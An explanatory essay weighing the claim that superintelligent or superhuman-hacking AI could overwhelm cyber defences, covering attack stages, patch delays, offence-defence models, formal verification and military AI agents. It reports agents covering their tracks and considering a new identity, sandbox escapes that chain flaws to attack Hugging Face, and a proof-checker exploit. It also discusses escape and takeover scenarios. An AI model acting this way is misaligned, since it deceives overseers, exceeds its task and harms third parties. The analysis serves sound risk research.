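# Superintelligent AI as a threat to cybersecurity: the case for preparing before the capability exists, and the objections

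## What the claim is and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every area of thought. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown one. Some researchers argue that a superintelligence, or even a narrower AI that outdid every human expert at breaking into computers, could overwhelm the defences of the computers that hospitals, banks and governments depend on, and that society has to prepare before such an AI exists. Others reply that the threat is speculative, or that worrying about it distracts from today's attacks. The dispute was almost entirely theoretical for years, but it is less so now because AI systems already find and exploit serious flaws without human help.

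### How an attack works

A hypothetical hospital's website lets patients upload referral letters. The page should accept only documents, but the programmer wrote a check that tests only the file's name, not its contents. An outsider can rename a program to look like a letter, upload it, and get the hospital's web server to run it.

That faulty check is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker could use. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weak security procedures, so a hospital with flawless programs could still have vulnerabilities. The *Vulnerability* page from CERT/CC, a long-established centre for handling such flaws, lists design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes.

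The example fits well with the four stages of an attack in *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In the survey stage, the attacker scans the hospital's public addresses and notices the upload page. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use the flaw, here by sending the disguised file. In the breach stage, the attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what it should not. Finding a flaw and building a reliable exploit for it are separate tasks.

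The damage happens in the last stage, which the NCSC calls "affect" and which is often the longest. Control of one web server gives the attacker little. But that server holds a file with the password to the records database, and an administrator has used the same password on other machines. A different password on the second machine might have stopped the attack, but with this one the attacker logs in, looks for further passwords, and after repeating this a few times controls an administrator's account with access to nearly everything. The attacker then copies the patient records, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

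If the makers of the upload software do not know about the flaw, and so have not patched it, the flaw is a zero-day. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has known about it, according to RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). Usage varies, which affects the statistics. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) count a flaw as a zero-day only if somebody maliciously exploited it before a public patch came out. By that definition, Google's analysts found 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 for the previous four years. The total excludes flaws that attackers have found but not yet used, so an AI could find thousands without changing the count until somebody exploited them and the attacks were detected.

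Once the makers learn of the flaw, they write a fix, which the hospital has to install. Patch delay is the time between a defender discovering a flaw and the fix being installed on the systems at risk. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a news summary of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly data breach study, gives a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those already under attack, down from 38%. The data end in October 2025, before the boom in AI-assisted flaw-hunting, so AI does not explain the decline. Verizon's analysts attribute it to the growing number of flaws.

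Attackers can be quicker than the organizations that need to patch. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reported that RAND researchers found a median of 22 days from the discovery of an exploitable flaw to a fully working exploit. People did that work, years before current AI. According to the NCSC, attackers turn a zero-day into an off-the-shelf tool once it becomes public, sometimes within days. A hospital that is slow to install patches may therefore be in more danger just after a patch comes out than before.

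Some of the hospital's machines will never get an update. Its scanner, for example, might run on software whose maker stopped issuing updates years ago. That would make the scanner a legacy system, meaning old hardware or software still in use that is slow, costly or impossible to update. RAND's researchers called flaws in such abandoned code "immortal".

### General superintelligence and superhuman hacking

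The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual definition of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do many things worse than a single brain. By the same reasoning, a state's hacking agency is not a superintelligence, even if its staff have broken into many networks.

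Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists hacking among the "superpowers" a superintelligent AI might have, but hacking is only one of the fields he considers. Superhuman hacking is the narrower ability to beat the best human experts at nearly all kinds of cyberattack, with or without general superintelligence. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "cybersecurity superintelligence" for a similar idea, the point at which AI surpasses the best humans across virtually all cyber disciplines, in every industry from office computing to robotics, and under real conditions such as incomplete information and opponents who adapt. The term covers defence as well as attack.

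They trace progress towards that point through three systems. In PentestGPT (2023), a language model advised a human, who typed the commands. CAI (2025) ran the tools itself. G-CTR (2026) adds game theory. It maps possible attack steps from the logs, computes an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither attacker nor defender gains by changing strategy alone), and adds a summary to the AI's instructions. In 44 tests on a cyber range, a simulated network that tests an attacker's skill over many linked steps, this addition raised the success rate from 20.0% to 42.9%.

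The comparison with people is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. On 54 capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into a target to retrieve hidden text, CAI was 938 times faster than humans at forensics and 774 times faster at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It was slower than humans at exploiting flaws in programs, and took about twice as long as they did at cryptography. The human times are also strange, adding up to nearly ten days for the "very easy" challenges and about three hours for the "insane" ones. Even if all 54 challenges had been very easy, ten days would be more than four hours each, so the human times probably include periods when nobody was working.

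Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues themselves say that true autonomy is out of reach in real incident response. Most of them work at Alias Robotics, and the paper ranks that company's models but declares no competing interests. The definition is still useful, but the evidence that anyone had met it by early 2026 is weak. The comparison with humans dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

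Superhuman hacking could well arrive before general superintelligence, and almost by definition it cannot arrive much later. An AI that beats the best people in virtually all fields also beats them at hacking, unless hacking is one of the exceptions that "virtually" allows. But an AI could beat people at hacking without being generally superintelligent, just as chess programs have beaten every human for decades and can do nothing else. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so developers can train and test an AI on enormous numbers of attempts. General wisdom has no such check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by the independent research group METR, reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR expects ability to vary greatly between domains. Much of hacking is tidy by comparison, though some of it, such as talking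 a suspicious employee out of a password, is messy.

### The claim in three parts

The case for preparing runs together three statements:

1. Capability: AI will far exceed the best human hackers.
2. Collapse: defences would then fail on a large scale.
3. Timing: preparation has to begin before this happens.

The claims about capability, collapse and timing can each be true or false independently. Defences might hold even if AI far exceeded every human hacker, because software makers could use the same AI to find and fix the flaws first. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes, records a more general form of this point, made against Bostrom by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Defences might also collapse without superhuman AI, if thousands of cheap copies of a merely competent one attacked hospitals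 that had left known flaws open. The timing claim could be false even if the other two were true, either because the repairs turned out to be quick or because nothing done in advance would help against so strong an attacker.

Controlled tests mostly measure capability. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length here means the time a human expert needs. METR's researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and record how long they take. They then run the AI on the same tasks and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts the AI's chance of success at 50%.

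A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person; the AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, which is a problem because people most want to measure the strongest models. For hacking in particular, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026, and two later models exceeded that trend. Forecasts of superhuman hacking extend such trends, so they have the same weaknesses.

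Cyber ranges come closer to a real attack. The one in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI's staff estimate that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An AI that finishes the range has shown skill, which is evidence for capability. The range cannot settle questions about collapse, such as how the AI would fare against a hospital with an alert security team.

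Collapse depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Writers define the term differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to mean the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses it to mean the comparative investment each side needs to win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other uses, including the extent of the damage and the incentive to strike first. These measures can diverge, since attacks might come to require less investment while each one does less harm.

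Nobody has seen attackers and defenders both use very strong AI, so the main evidence on how the balance between them would shift comes from theoretical arguments and formal models. Their conclusions hold only as far as their assumptions do. For instance, defenders may win in a model where both sides invest heavily, but that result would not apply to a hospital that invests nothing. Past and present attacks show how real organisations behave under pressure, but the attackers were people, or AI much weaker than that.

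When to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes compared with how much warning there will be. Historical cases and patch records are evidence about the first, and forecasts are evidence about the second. One hope is that defenders will get a head start, a period in which they can use a new AI capability before attackers have it. A developer might create one by giving a new model to software makers first. The head start would end, at the latest, when attackers could get something equally good elsewhere. AISI found that an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, trailed the best models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. That is longer than the median patch delay of 43 days, but a head start of that length would not help a scanner that will never get a patch, and it would do little for organisations that leave most known flaws unfixed.

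### Two routes to harm

People could use a superintelligent AI to carry out cyberattacks, or the AI could attack without being told to. Criminals and governments already use today's AI in their attacks. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time its analysts caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that they believe AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google's discovery may have prevented that.

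An event at AISI in July 2026 comes nearer to the other route. The institute had set AI agents to solve simulated hacking challenges inside isolated virtual machines. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that one agent proposed harmful code to outsiders, and that when people publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under another identity. AISI's investigators found no resulting real-world harm. The agent's testers had assigned it a hacking task, so it was overreaching in pursuit of that task rather than running a campaign of its own.

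The people-directed route requires only that someone with bad intentions gets access, which is the weaker assumption. The two routes also call for different remedies. Restricting who may use a model, or prosecuting those who misuse it, does nothing about an AI that acts against its developer's wishes. The developer needs effective training, monitoring and containment to deal with that. Patching the hospital's upload page helps in both cases.

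### The two main objections

One objection is that the threat is speculative. Nobody has observed a superintelligent AI, so the case for costly preparation rests on argument and extrapolation. The other objection is that preparing for a future attacker diverts money and attention from protecting the people whom ordinary attackers are harming now.

The objection that the claim is speculative applies to the parts about capability and collapse. Tests, real events and the record of past forecasts can strengthen or weaken that objection. The objection about present harms concerns priorities, so it could hold even if all three parts of the claim were true. Survey experiments bear on it by testing whether people who read about catastrophic AI risks come to care less about present ones. But these experiments measure attitudes, which may not determine how much a hospital spends on security.

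## Why a superintelligent attacker might overwhelm defences

### Hacking as a superpower

The best-known version of the argument is in chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 8* notes, Bostrom counts an AI's hacking as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do in combination. The AI would have to outdo every intelligence agency, criminal gang and security company put together, presumably including any AI they use.

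An AI this capable would overwhelm most defences almost by definition. That definition doesn't settle whether such an AI is possible, or whether a much less capable one could do the same damage.

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI uses hacking to get hardware, money and infrastructure, and to help it escape human control. It first becomes good at improving itself, which may give it any superpowers it still lacks, such as social manipulation. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless, and finally carries out its plan in the open. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists the claim that a superintelligence would have such powers separately from the claims about what it would want. If people direct the attack, they supply the motive, so only the claim about ability has to be true.

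Ernest Davis objects that more intelligence need not bring more power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humans to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant, which has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice. I expect this objection to be weaker for hacking than for most fields, because a hacker who finds a flaw in a system on the internet can often use it without building anything physical.

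### Yampolskiy's argument that every defence fails

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy starts with the defences rather than the attacker. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), he proposes a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which holds that every security system will eventually fail, including those that have not failed yet. (The co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is presumably a joke.) The paper supports the theorem with a long list of failures, from picked locks and prison escapes to bribed police officers and broken cryptographic protocols.

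The claim that every defence eventually falls is a generalisation from history and has not been proved. It is also impossible to refute, since any system still standing can be counted as one that will fall later. More importantly, it has no timescale. A vault that somebody breaks into once in fifty years fits the rule as well as a website that is breached every week, but a bank can tolerate a break-in that rare. Defences would collapse on a large scale only if many of them failed at about the same time.

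When ordinary security fails, people lose money or privacy, or occasionally their lives, and defenders learn from the failure. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that a single failure to control a superintelligent system could be an existential catastrophe, leaving no chance to learn from it. Ordinary security therefore aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while controlling a superintelligence would require preventing all of them, which they consider unachievable.

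The paper is mainly about AI that fails to do what its makers intended. Its timeline runs from a 1959 "General Problem Solver" that could not solve real problems to a 2016 chatbot that became abusive, and it deliberately omits failures caused by hacking. Part of the reasoning carries over to attacks by AI, since firewalls and passwords fail whoever is attacking them. The point about recovery applies directly to a superintelligence that escapes and attacks on its own. It does not automatically apply to criminals who use a very capable AI against a hospital, because the hospital can rebuild and other hospitals can learn from its mistakes. To extend the point to that case, one would have to show that the attack could disable so much at once that recovery became impossible.

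Yampolskiy and Spellchecker conclude from their timeline that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. That rule would also apply to an attacker, so an AI designed to break in unnoticed should sometimes fail to break in or get noticed. In *AI Is the Future of Cybersecurity, for Better and for Worse*, Yampolskiy expects an explosion of network break-ins but calls AI the best hope of defending against them.

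### How the attacker could win

Software is unusually well suited to automated attack. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *When AIs Start Hacking* (Schneier on Security, 2021) explains that an AI needs formal rules, a goal and feedback before it can invent a hack, and that the ambiguity of most human systems would protect them for a while. Programs have little of that ambiguity because they consist of formal rules, and an AI can get feedback by having a computer check whether an exploit works.

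*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes a loop in which a model proposes an exploit, and a computer runs it against the target and keeps it if it works. The loop can succeed even if nearly every guess is wrong, because a wrong guess wastes only computing time.

Kang and Kim also formalise the attacker's advantage. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, does something forbidden. The attacker needs to show that Viol(P, x, s) is true for some x and s, a Σ₁ statement, which one working exploit proves. The defender needs to show that it is false for every x and s, a Π₁ statement, which no finite list of passed tests can prove unless the list is known to cover every case. Kang and Kim prove that any computable method of proposing attacks, combined with any computable rule for when to give up, will classify infinitely many unsafe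 programs as safe. Making the tester more intelligent changes which flaws it finds first but does not remove this limit.

A single flaw is often too minor to do much harm, so attackers combine several. In the hospital attack, the faulty upload check became serious only because the server held a password that somebody had reused. A network with 100 minor flaws has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations would be no use to an attacker, but no human team could examine them all, and an AI might. Kang and Kim describe a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment by chaining previously unknown vulnerabilities, and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

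Speed helps the attacker most where the defender is slow. People needed a median of 22 days to write an exploit, and patching a flaw took a median of 43 days. If both periods began on the same day, which they often don't, the typical organisation would be exposed for three weeks. An AI that wrote the exploit within an hour would double that to six weeks, but cutting the hour to a second would add almost nothing. Much of the danger from speed therefore arises well before superintelligence.

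Developers can also copy an AI, which nobody can do with a skilled hacker. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing AI research at 100 times human pace. The same copies could look for security flaws instead. That would equal the labour of a million people, or fewer if the copies duplicated one another's work. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could produce a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure. They name power and water systems as easy targets because operators may leave flaws there unpatched for years. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient.

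Cheap labour also changes what an attacker does after getting in. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that criminals have relied on generic methods such as ransomware because tailoring an attack to each victim cost too much. An AI could read everything on a stolen disk, work out what the victim would pay most to protect, and do the same for thousands of victims, without needing any new zero-days.

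The same ability to tailor attacks makes deception more dangerous. An email asking for a password is more convincing if it refers to yesterday's meeting and comes from the right colleague's account. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect highly capable AI to use bribery and blackmail as well as persuasion. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, replies that fooling one person is not enough if several people must approve a dangerous action through separate channels. That is a good reason to require such approvals, but many organisations don't, and let one administrator delete everything.

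Breaking encryption would be the most far-reaching of these methods. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and the signatures that computers use to check whether an update comes from its maker. An attacker who could forge those signatures could disguise an attack as a security patch. But attackers rarely have to break the encryption itself, because stealing the key or reading a message before the sender's computer encrypts it works just as well.

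### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an attacker emails all 1,000 employees of a hospital, and each has a 0.5% chance of typing a password into a fake login page. If the employees decide independently, the chance that all of them resist is 0.995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.7%. The attacker therefore has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one password. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the formula is:

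chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts cost almost nothing, an attacker can make up for better defences by trying more often. Suppose each employee has a 0.5% chance of falling for a malicious email. About 139 emails would then give the attacker an even chance of fooling at least one employee, and 1,000 would give a 99.3% chance. Training that cut each employee's risk tenfold, to 0.05%, would lower the attacker's chance over 1,000 emails to 39%, but sending 10,000 emails would bring it back to 99.3%.

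This depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose that 90% of hospitals require a physical security key at login, which makes a stolen password useless, and that at the other 10% each email has a 5% chance of working. The average chance per email is still 0.5%. But an attacker who picks one hospital at random and sends it 1,000 emails now succeeds only about 10% of the time, and sending a million would not improve those odds, because the attempts at a protected hospital all fail for the same reason. Copies of one AI could have a similar problem, because if one copy overlooks a flaw, the other 9,999 may overlook it too.

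Shared causes can also make mass failure much more likely, which matters more for the claim about collapse than the chance that at least one attack succeeds. Imagine one attack on each of 1,000 hospitals, again with an average success rate of 0.5%. If the outcomes are independent, about five attacks succeed, and the chance that 50 do is negligible. Now suppose that all the hospitals run the same records software, and that there is a 10% chance it contains a flaw the attacker can use. If it does, each attack has a 5% chance of success; if it doesn't, every attack fails. The average is still five successes, but the chance of at least one drops from 99.3% to about 10%, while the chance of a mass failure, with about 50 hospitals breached, rises from almost zero to roughly one in twenty or more.

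Detection can also stop an attacker who relies on making many attempts. Suppose the attacker sends the emails one at a time, and each employee who resists has a 5% chance of reporting the email, after which the security team blocks the whole campaign. If p is the chance that an email succeeds and d is the chance that a failed attempt is reported, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is at most p / (p + (1 − p)d). With p at 0.5%, that is about 9%, however many employees there are. If the reporting rate were 1%, it would be 33%.

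The attacker can get around this in two ways. It can send all 1,000 emails at once, which restores the 99.3% as long as it can use a stolen password before the security team reacts. It can also practise in private on its own copy of the hospital's software, where it can fail a million times without setting off an alarm, so the hospital sees only the attempt that works.

Once inside, the attacker often needs several steps in a row to succeed, which favours the defender. An attack with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success and no second tries, succeeds only 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A modest improvement in skill can therefore make a long attack likely to succeed, which is a better reason to worry about very capable AI than the number of emails it could send.

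### What intelligence cannot overcome

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Tegmark and Omohundro base a programme of defence on the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They propose building computers for which a successful attack is provably impossible.

The standard example is seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs may do. seL4's developers have a machine-checked proof that its code behaves as its specification requires. According to the seL4 project, the proof rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. Attackers have long used buffer overflows to insert their own instructions.

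A finite proof can cover an unlimited number of possible attacks without checking each one. In the usual method, as Kang and Kim describe it, the prover picks a property of the program's state, such as "no program can write to another's memory", and shows that it holds at the start, that every step preserves it, and that nothing forbidden can happen while it holds. It follows that no input can ever cause anything forbidden, so even a superintelligent attacker could search forever without finding one that does.

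Tegmark and Omohundro warn that if a safety property has no proof, a sufficiently powerful AI may well find a way to violate it. They argue that such a way must exist because real computers have finitely many states. The argument is sound if no proof exists even in principle. But a computer with n bits of memory has up to 2^n states, and a proof that had to check them all would be far too long for anyone to write. A program can therefore be safe even though nobody has proved it, but it would be unwise for a hospital to assume that its unproved systems are safe.

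Luuk makes a related reply to the premise that every complex system has a flaw leading to its most critical functions and that a superintelligence will find it. The attacker has to find such a flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responds. Whether it can do all of that depends on how the particular system is built, so calling the attacker superintelligent does not establish that it can.

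Some encryption is safe from any amount of computation. In a one-time pad, the sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses the key again. An eavesdropper who tries every key gets every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which is real. But both sides need a huge supply of secret key in advance, so nearly everybody uses ciphers with short keys instead.

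Even a key as short as 256 bits rules out guessing. It has about 10^77 possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need more than 10^45 years to try them all. A superintelligence might instead find a shortcut. *Governable AI* (2025) describes modern cryptography as unbreakable even for an AI with infinite intelligence, as long as the underlying assumptions hold. One of those assumptions is that the mathematical problems behind everyday encryption are hard. Nobody has publicly proved this, and the cryptographic results of 2026 make possible shortcuts more than a theoretical worry.

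Physical separation is a simpler protection. An attacker on the internet cannot reach a machine with no connection to anything, and cannot delete a printed list. A hospital that keeps a copy of its records in a disconnected vault can restore them after an attack, although the vault does nothing about records the attacker has already copied. Separation fails if something carries data across the gap, as a USB stick probably did for Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Some machines also need a connection to be useful, such as a hospital scanner that has to send its images elsewhere.

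Waiting for tests is also a physical limit. Luuk modelled agents that search for useful ideas when every test takes a fixed time. An agent with intelligence β picks the best available idea with probability β, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r of the ideas are useful. Its chance of picking a useful idea is β + (1 − β)r. If one idea in ten is useful, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the smarter agent finds useful ideas about 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds the ratio of the two intelligences, which is nine in this example.

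That ceiling is less reassuring than it sounds because it is the gap in intelligence that Luuk assumed, and a weaker comparison agent gave a ceiling of 1,000. Both agents also choose from the same pool, whereas a superintelligent attacker might think of things nobody else would. Luuk also accepts that tests in purely digital settings can be very quick. Most hacking is much closer to that case than to slow physical experiments. In the simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when tests were as slow as physical experiments, but only 9.4 at digital speed.

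When Luuk added compulsory authorisation delays to the digital search, the smarter agent's speed advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The agent had wasted so little time before that waiting now made up most of the time it took. It was still faster, but requiring a day's wait and a second person's approval before anyone can erase the backups gives defenders time to notice even a brilliant attacker.

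### What the proofs leave out

A proof covers a mathematical model of a system, but attackers target the real system, which may differ from the model. The seL4 developers' original article, *seL4*, assumed that the hardware, boot code, hand-written assembly code and compiler (which translates the program into machine instructions) were correct. They later extended the proof to the machine instructions, which removed the need to trust the compiler. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind much of this work, says that faults may remain in some low-level parts, which people have reviewed by hand.

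The proof that secrets do not leak has a further gap. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the hardware model does not capture every channel through which information can escape. For example, a program may be able to work out a secret from how long an operation takes. A superintelligent attacker would be well suited to finding channels that the modellers left out.

Kang and Kim name four risks that remain after a successful proof. The program that checks the proof may have a bug, the logical theory behind it may be inconsistent, the formal definition of "safe" may not say what people meant, and the model may not match the machine people use. Inconsistency is the least worrying, since logicians have studied the standard theories for a century. Bugs in checkers are a practical problem. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several bugs that AI had helped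 to find, including one that an OpenAI agent had used to "prove" a falsehood in two ways.

The July 2026 escape shows how a model of a system can fail to match the real system. According to Kang and Kim, the sandbox's testers treated its package registry as a channel for fetching software. But the registry could also send requests to other servers, and the agents escaped through it. A flawless proof based on the testers' understanding of the sandbox would not have stopped them.

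People are even harder to include in a formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the system could meet that specification while the attacker read every file. Tegmark and Omohundro propose to take dangerous decisions away from small groups of people and have tamper-proof hardware enforce the rules, but somebody still has to write those rules and decide who may change them.

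Proofs are still useful. The seL4 proof rules out many of the flaws that attackers exploit and leaves people a shorter list of assumptions to examine. But most of a hospital's software has no such proof.

### A concrete mechanism: military AI cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, criticise AI safety researchers for describing loss of control in vague and a priori terms. They argue that such accounts show a catastrophe is conceivable but don't explain how an AI with bad goals would cause large-scale damage. A government could read these accounts and reasonably decide to wait for clearer signs. The criticism applies to Bostrom's list of superpowers, at least in summary, because the list covers what a superintelligence would use hacking for but very little about how the hacking would succeed.

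Dubber and Lazar describe an alternative that doesn't require superintelligence. A MAICA is a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations for a state. They go through the "cyber kill chain", the arms company Lockheed Martin's seven-stage description of an attack, and cite AI tools that could already do most of the work at every stage except the last, in which the attacker pursues the final goal. A MAICA would combine such tools under a planning module.

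In their example, a state tells the agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent finds the electoral commission's network, looks for known flaws and writes an exploit, along with a convincing email if somebody has to click on something. Once inside, it reads the commission's documents and learns that staff print the voter rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers and backups a day before the printing. The example also shows the value of paper records, since rolls printed two weeks before the vote would have spoiled the plan unless the agent had read about that too and struck earlier.

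An attack like this would be serious but not catastrophic. Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why MAICAs could do far worse. First, states would aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those gives the most leverage, and might field them before testing them properly. Second, an agent that escaped control could copy itself across the world, splitting its model between many machines and replacing any parts that defenders removed. They contrast this with a rogue military robot, which would soon run out of fuel and ammunition.

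The account of the break-in has held up well. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar called autonomous decision-making the weakest link. In the July 2026 attack, about 700 agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and the company said an autonomous agent system carried out the intrusion from beginning to end. Still, an attack can be unreliable even when the agent has a working tool for every stage. If each of seven stages succeeds 90% of the time and the agent gets one try at each, the whole attack succeeds less than half the time.

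The account of global spread is weaker, because an agent that hides by scattering its model across distant machines gives up much of the speed that made it dangerous. Dubber and Lazar admit that delays and limited bandwidth would slow such a model, but call these engineering hurdles. If the model is spread over ten machines with a 50-millisecond delay between each, every word of its reasoning takes half a second to pass through all ten, and 1,000 words take more than eight minutes. The agent could avoid this by running whole copies on powerful machines, but there are fewer of those and their owners are more likely to notice.

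Dubber and Lazar have a reasonable answer to the objection that defenders would notice so much traffic: thieves have repeatedly moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without being detected in time. A few surviving copies might be enough for a MAICA to persist. To shut down power and water in many places at once, it would need working access to many differently built systems, and would have to keep that access hidden until it attacked. They point out that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 with no intelligence at all. This is good evidence that simple code can spread widely and do great harm. But the world recovered, and their paper does not estimate how much more a MAICA would have to destroy before recovery failed.

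## Who gains when attackers and defenders both have strong AI

In the case for collapse so far, attackers have strong AI and defenders are much as they are now. But the company that wrote the hospital's upload page could run the same AI on its own code. Attackers and defenders search for flaws in much the same way, but defenders then fix the flaws instead of writing exploits for them.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists defensive abilities that attackers could reuse. An AI that writes patches could also write exploits, and one that installs patches across a network could install malware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether building AI for defence makes people safer overall.

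Some work helps only defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of rewriting programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent errors such as buffer overflows. The survey also lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. Attackers need only one success, and they choose whom to strike and when. Defenders design the network, can monitor everything on it, and can run a larger AI there than an intruder could hide. The survey concludes that the subject is too varied for a single answer. Counting arguments doesn't show how much each one matters, but a quantitative model can at least show which facts the answer depends on.

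### Attack first, defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides' investments grow together. In their model of cyberattacks, a program has N flaws, the attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, and the defender makes enough to find D. The attacker gets a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed:

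expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose the hospital's records software has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the defender will on average know about one of the attacker's 10, which leaves the attacker with nine zero-days. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 zero-days. At 90 each, the attacker is back to nine, and at 100 each, it has none. More effort by both sides helps the attacker until each is finding half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

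Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools as a form of investment, so their model also covers AI. If AI made both sides ten times as productive, the effect would depend on how many flaws each was already finding. If each was finding five, the number of zero-days would rise from about five to 25. If each was finding ten, it would fall from nine to zero. Nobody has measured how many flaws each side finds now.

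They find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps in its line where an attacker can concentrate its forces, but a large enough army can fill the whole front. France, for instance, did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap. Missile defence is probably different, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship could hardly launch enough of them to block every path. Adding missiles on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

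Defence therefore wins at high investment only if the defender can cover every weak point and covering one makes it nearly useless to the attacker. For software, the second condition requires flaws to be fixed almost as soon as they are found, which does not happen at a hospital that takes 43 days to install a patch. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that the model's result helps only organisations that invest.

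### A race to each flaw

A simple model can add the patch delay back. Its rates are invented for illustration and are not a forecast. An attacker searching for a particular flaw finds it at rate a per year, so the chance that the attacker hasn't found it after t years is e^(−at). A defender finds the same flaw at rate d per year, and the patch then takes a further time L to reach the hospital's machines.

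The defender has to do two things to win. It must find the flaw first, which happens with probability d/(a+d), or one half if the rates are equal. The attacker must then fail to find the flaw during the patch delay, which has probability e^(−aL), because in this model an unsuccessful search so far doesn't change the attacker's chances from then on. Multiplying the two gives the defender's chance of winning, and the attacker gets the rest:

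chance that the attacker finds the flaw before the patch = 1 − [d/(a+d)] × e^(−aL)

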